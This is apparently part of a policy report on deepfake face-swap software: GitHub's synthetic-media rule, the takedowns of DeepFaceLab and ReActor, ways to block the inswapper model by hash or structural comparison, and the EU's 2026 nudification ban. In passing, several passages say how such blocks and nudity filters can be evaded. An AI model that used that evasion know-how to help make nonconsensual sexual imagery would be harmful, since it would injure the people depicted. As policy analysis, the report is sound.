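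On 18 April 2024 GitHub proposed a rule specifically for deepfake tools and invited comments until 20 May. The rule would ban projects built to use synthetic media for nonconsensual intimate imagery or disinformation, and any that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such uses. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) cites that year's elections, several prominent cases of sexual deepfakes and the resulting proposals for new laws. GitHub modelled the rule on its malware policy, which lets security researchers share code that attackers could also use but forbids projects that take part in active attacks.

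GitHub adopted the rule in May. The current version also covers large language models, and its banned purposes include child sexual abuse material and violent extremist propaganda as well as nonconsensual intimate imagery. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub looks at how its developers configure and market it, what they write in the README, which outside sites they link to and what kind of help they give users.

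### What developers objected to

Many developers who commented thought the rule was too vague. One pointed out that people often make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, usually by adding a small model trained on pictures of a particular person. If GitHub banned Stable Diffusion, it would lose a widely used general tool, but if it didn't, the rule would do little to prevent deepfakes. A GitHub employee replied in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* that general-purpose tools could stay and that the aim was to limit "the availability of tools configured for harm to a mass audience".

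Another commenter predicted that developers would market a banned tool as something else, and suggested acting against the finished images instead. But GitHub hosts code, and most of the images circulate on sites it does not control. A third asked why GitHub had left up programs for cheating in online games, which the commenter thought had no good use either. GitHub answered only that it was making no further policy changes at the time.

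The most detailed objection came from iperov, the developer of DeepFaceLab, who said GitHub would remove the project in three days. iperov argued that such removals would drive developers underground and leave researchers with nothing to train deepfake detectors on. iperov had spent several years on an improved face-replacement method and planned to publish it, but now intended to offer it only to "VIP customers".

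The point about detection has some merit, since Pirogov and Artemev needed working copies of inswapper and SimSwap to make their 500,000 test images. But researchers can keep using the copies they already have, and they do not need a tool to be available to everyone. The concern that developers might keep new methods private is harder to answer, because detectors would then be used on kinds of fakes that nobody had been able to study.

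GitHub wanted the project to stop linking to sites that promote nonconsensual intimate imagery, and offered more time. It had not asked iperov to change the software. iperov said the support team had named MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, and protested that the links led only to its forum. The developer also feared that GitHub would make new demands a year later.

GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab and several other repositories by October 2024, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. The group claims, without giving a source, that DeepFaceLab's code produced 95% of all deepfakes. DeepFaceLab does not use inswapper, so its removal did not restrict InsightFace's model.

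Other projects remained on GitHub despite the new rule. In January 2025, WIRED reported that it had found more than a dozen GitHub projects linked to deepfake pornography, and that code GitHub had already taken down was still available in other repositories.

### ReActor's removal and return

ReActor, Gourieff's face-swap extension, depends on inswapper. In June 2024, weeks after the rule took effect, its GitHub page still advertised it as "without NSFW filter" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual content). GitHub later disabled the ComfyUI version. *FaceSwap with the Inswapper Model*, a page by InstaSD, a company that runs ComfyUI for customers, dates this to late 2024. However, a thread called "Reactor GitHub disabled" on Gourieff's Hugging Face page seems to date from early 2025, so it is unclear whether GitHub acted before or after WIRED's report.

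GitHub's explanation for the removal is not on record. In *Simple Guide to Face Swap in ComfyUI Using ReActor Node*, Amal blames users who "used it improperly" but gives no examples. InstaSD writes that Gourieff's program has since changed to comply with GitHub's rules, which suggests the synthetic-media rule was the reason.

ComfyDeploy's *Nodes Browser* lists the new version as "SFW-Friendly", and InstaSD's *ReActorFaceSwap Node Documentation* describes a nudity detector meant to block adult material. Some users wanted the detector removed, and in 2025 one of them submitted a code change to do so, which Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* lists as closed. Anyone can still make the same change in a private copy, but they may not need to. Amal found the original version on another code-hosting site and preferred it, and InstaSD continued to run the original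 for its customers.

GitHub has not applied the same standard to all of Gourieff's work. A separate desktop program was still on the site in March 2026. Gourieff promoted it in *ReActor UI* as "uncensored" and as having "no forced NSFW** filter", though users can switch a filter on. The old ReActor page used similar wording, so either GitHub had not examined the desktop program or it had decided that an optional filter was enough.

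### Why general face-swap tools stay up

Under its rule, GitHub judges a project by its purpose and how its developers present it. Inswapper performs the same operation whether the target picture is a film still, a family photograph or pornography. A developer can therefore satisfy GitHub by removing links to a pornography forum, rewriting the README and adding a content check, while keeping the same weights in the program. The weights file alone is even harder to judge, because it can be posted in a repository with no description.

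These changes still help somewhat. Many users of one-click tools would not know how to remove a nudity detector, and a project that stops linking to MrDeepFakes also stops sending new users there. To go further, GitHub would have to ban face swapping altogether, including its use in film, satire and detection research, which it explicitly chose not to do. As a result, anyone with modest programming skills can turn a permitted tool back into a prohibited one.

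RunDiffusion stopped supplying inswapper_128 because of licensing, but it says face swapping "remains fully supported" and gives customers instructions for using an uploaded copy in three programs. It tells them to get the model from "its official source", although InsightFace has not clearly resumed public distribution, so many will probably download it from a mirror. The decision may reduce RunDiffusion's legal risk, but customers can still make the same swaps on its computers.

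### Blocking the file itself

A platform that wanted to remove inswapper itself, and not just particular pages, could start by searching for the file's hash. Hugging Face already records hashes for large files, so it could find copies of the common version, including renamed ones, and block new uploads that match. False matches are extremely unlikely because different files almost never share a SHA-256 hash.

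The same precision makes the block easy to evade, since changing a single byte is enough. The platform could add each altered version to its list, but only after somebody had found it. Unlike an ordinary file hash, PhotoDNA can recognise a picture after small edits. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation notes that GitHub uses it to find known images of child sexual abuse.

A platform could look for altered versions by comparing the network inside each ONNX file with inswapper's. Checking the number and size of the layers would narrow the search, and comparing the weights would settle most cases. Converting a model to half precision typically changes each weight by less than 0.05%, so the weights would remain almost identical. If someone had added a matrix, the other weights could still be compared. Further training would gradually move the weights away from the originals, and an encrypted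 archive would prevent the comparison.

Such a search would also turn up imitations of inswapper, such as somanchiu's ReSwapper, which is also available on Hugging Face. A comparison of structure would flag ReSwapper even though a hash block would miss it. The platform would then have to decide whether to remove only copies of InsightFace's file or any model that does the same job.

GitHub could also act against programs that download the file. It could search public code for inswapper's filename, hash or known addresses and tell developers to remove the download. This would make installation harder for new users. But developers could move the file to an address that GitHub did not recognise, or ask users to find it themselves, as s0md3v did in the first version of roop. They could also switch to a newer model such as FaceFusion's hyperswap.

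None of these measures affects copies on people's own computers. A platform can scan private repositories on its own servers but not on a competitor's, and scanning might block companies that have bought a licence from InsightFace and researchers who use the model within its terms. Platforms could share a list of hashes, but some hosts would probably not take part, and ReActor's original code has already moved to another host.

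Blocking inswapper could still be worthwhile on a site as large as Hugging Face, because it would break many automatic installers and shut down web apps that load the model from a mirror. These are the easiest ways for a newcomer to use the model. The redistribution argument from the 2024 notice would be enough to justify a block, so Hugging Face would not have to decide whether inswapper is too dangerous to host.

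### The EU ban on nudification

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban certain AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show them in sexually explicit activity, and separately covers child sexual abuse material.

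*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's conditions for providers (whoever puts the system on the market or into service). A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. A provider also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

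The inswapper file on its own may fall outside these rules. The AI Act applies to AI systems and general-purpose AI models, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Inswapper has a single function, so it is hardly general-purpose, and it needs other software to find a face and paste the result back. In the Swedish digital-rights blog post *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) also considers it uncertain whether the ban covers people who distribute only weights. He adds that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems.

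Developers of complete face-swap programs are more legally exposed. They can deny that their programs are intended for sexual deepfakes, but can hardly claim that this use was unforeseeable. Much then depends on their safeguards, which the European Union says can include content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. It also expects providers to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A program with a built-in nudity check therefore has a better defence than one sold as "uncensored". It is less clear what happens when a user deletes the check from open-source code, since that may or may not count as a "significant technical modification".

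Read literally, an exception in the law could permit pornographic face swaps. A system does not count as manipulating material if it neither increases the exposure of any intimate parts shown nor alters the nature of the sexual activity. Inswapper changes only the face, so when someone puts a woman's face on a performer in a pornographic video, the body is as exposed as before and the activity is the same.

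That is probably not what legislators meant. The ban also applies to systems that "generate" sexual material, and a swap creates a realistic sexual image of a person who was not in the original. The regulation's preamble gives minor examples of permitted changes, such as a different background or better contrast. Yet it also describes the ban as limited to cases where AI increases "the level of nudity or explicitness", which fits undressing apps better than face swaps. The Commission could settle the question in its guidelines. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

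The law also prohibits using any system to make such material, even a lawful one. Alexandersson believes this applies to private individuals, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law may still apply to them.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban had been in effect for one day, too short for regulators to have investigated and fined anyone.
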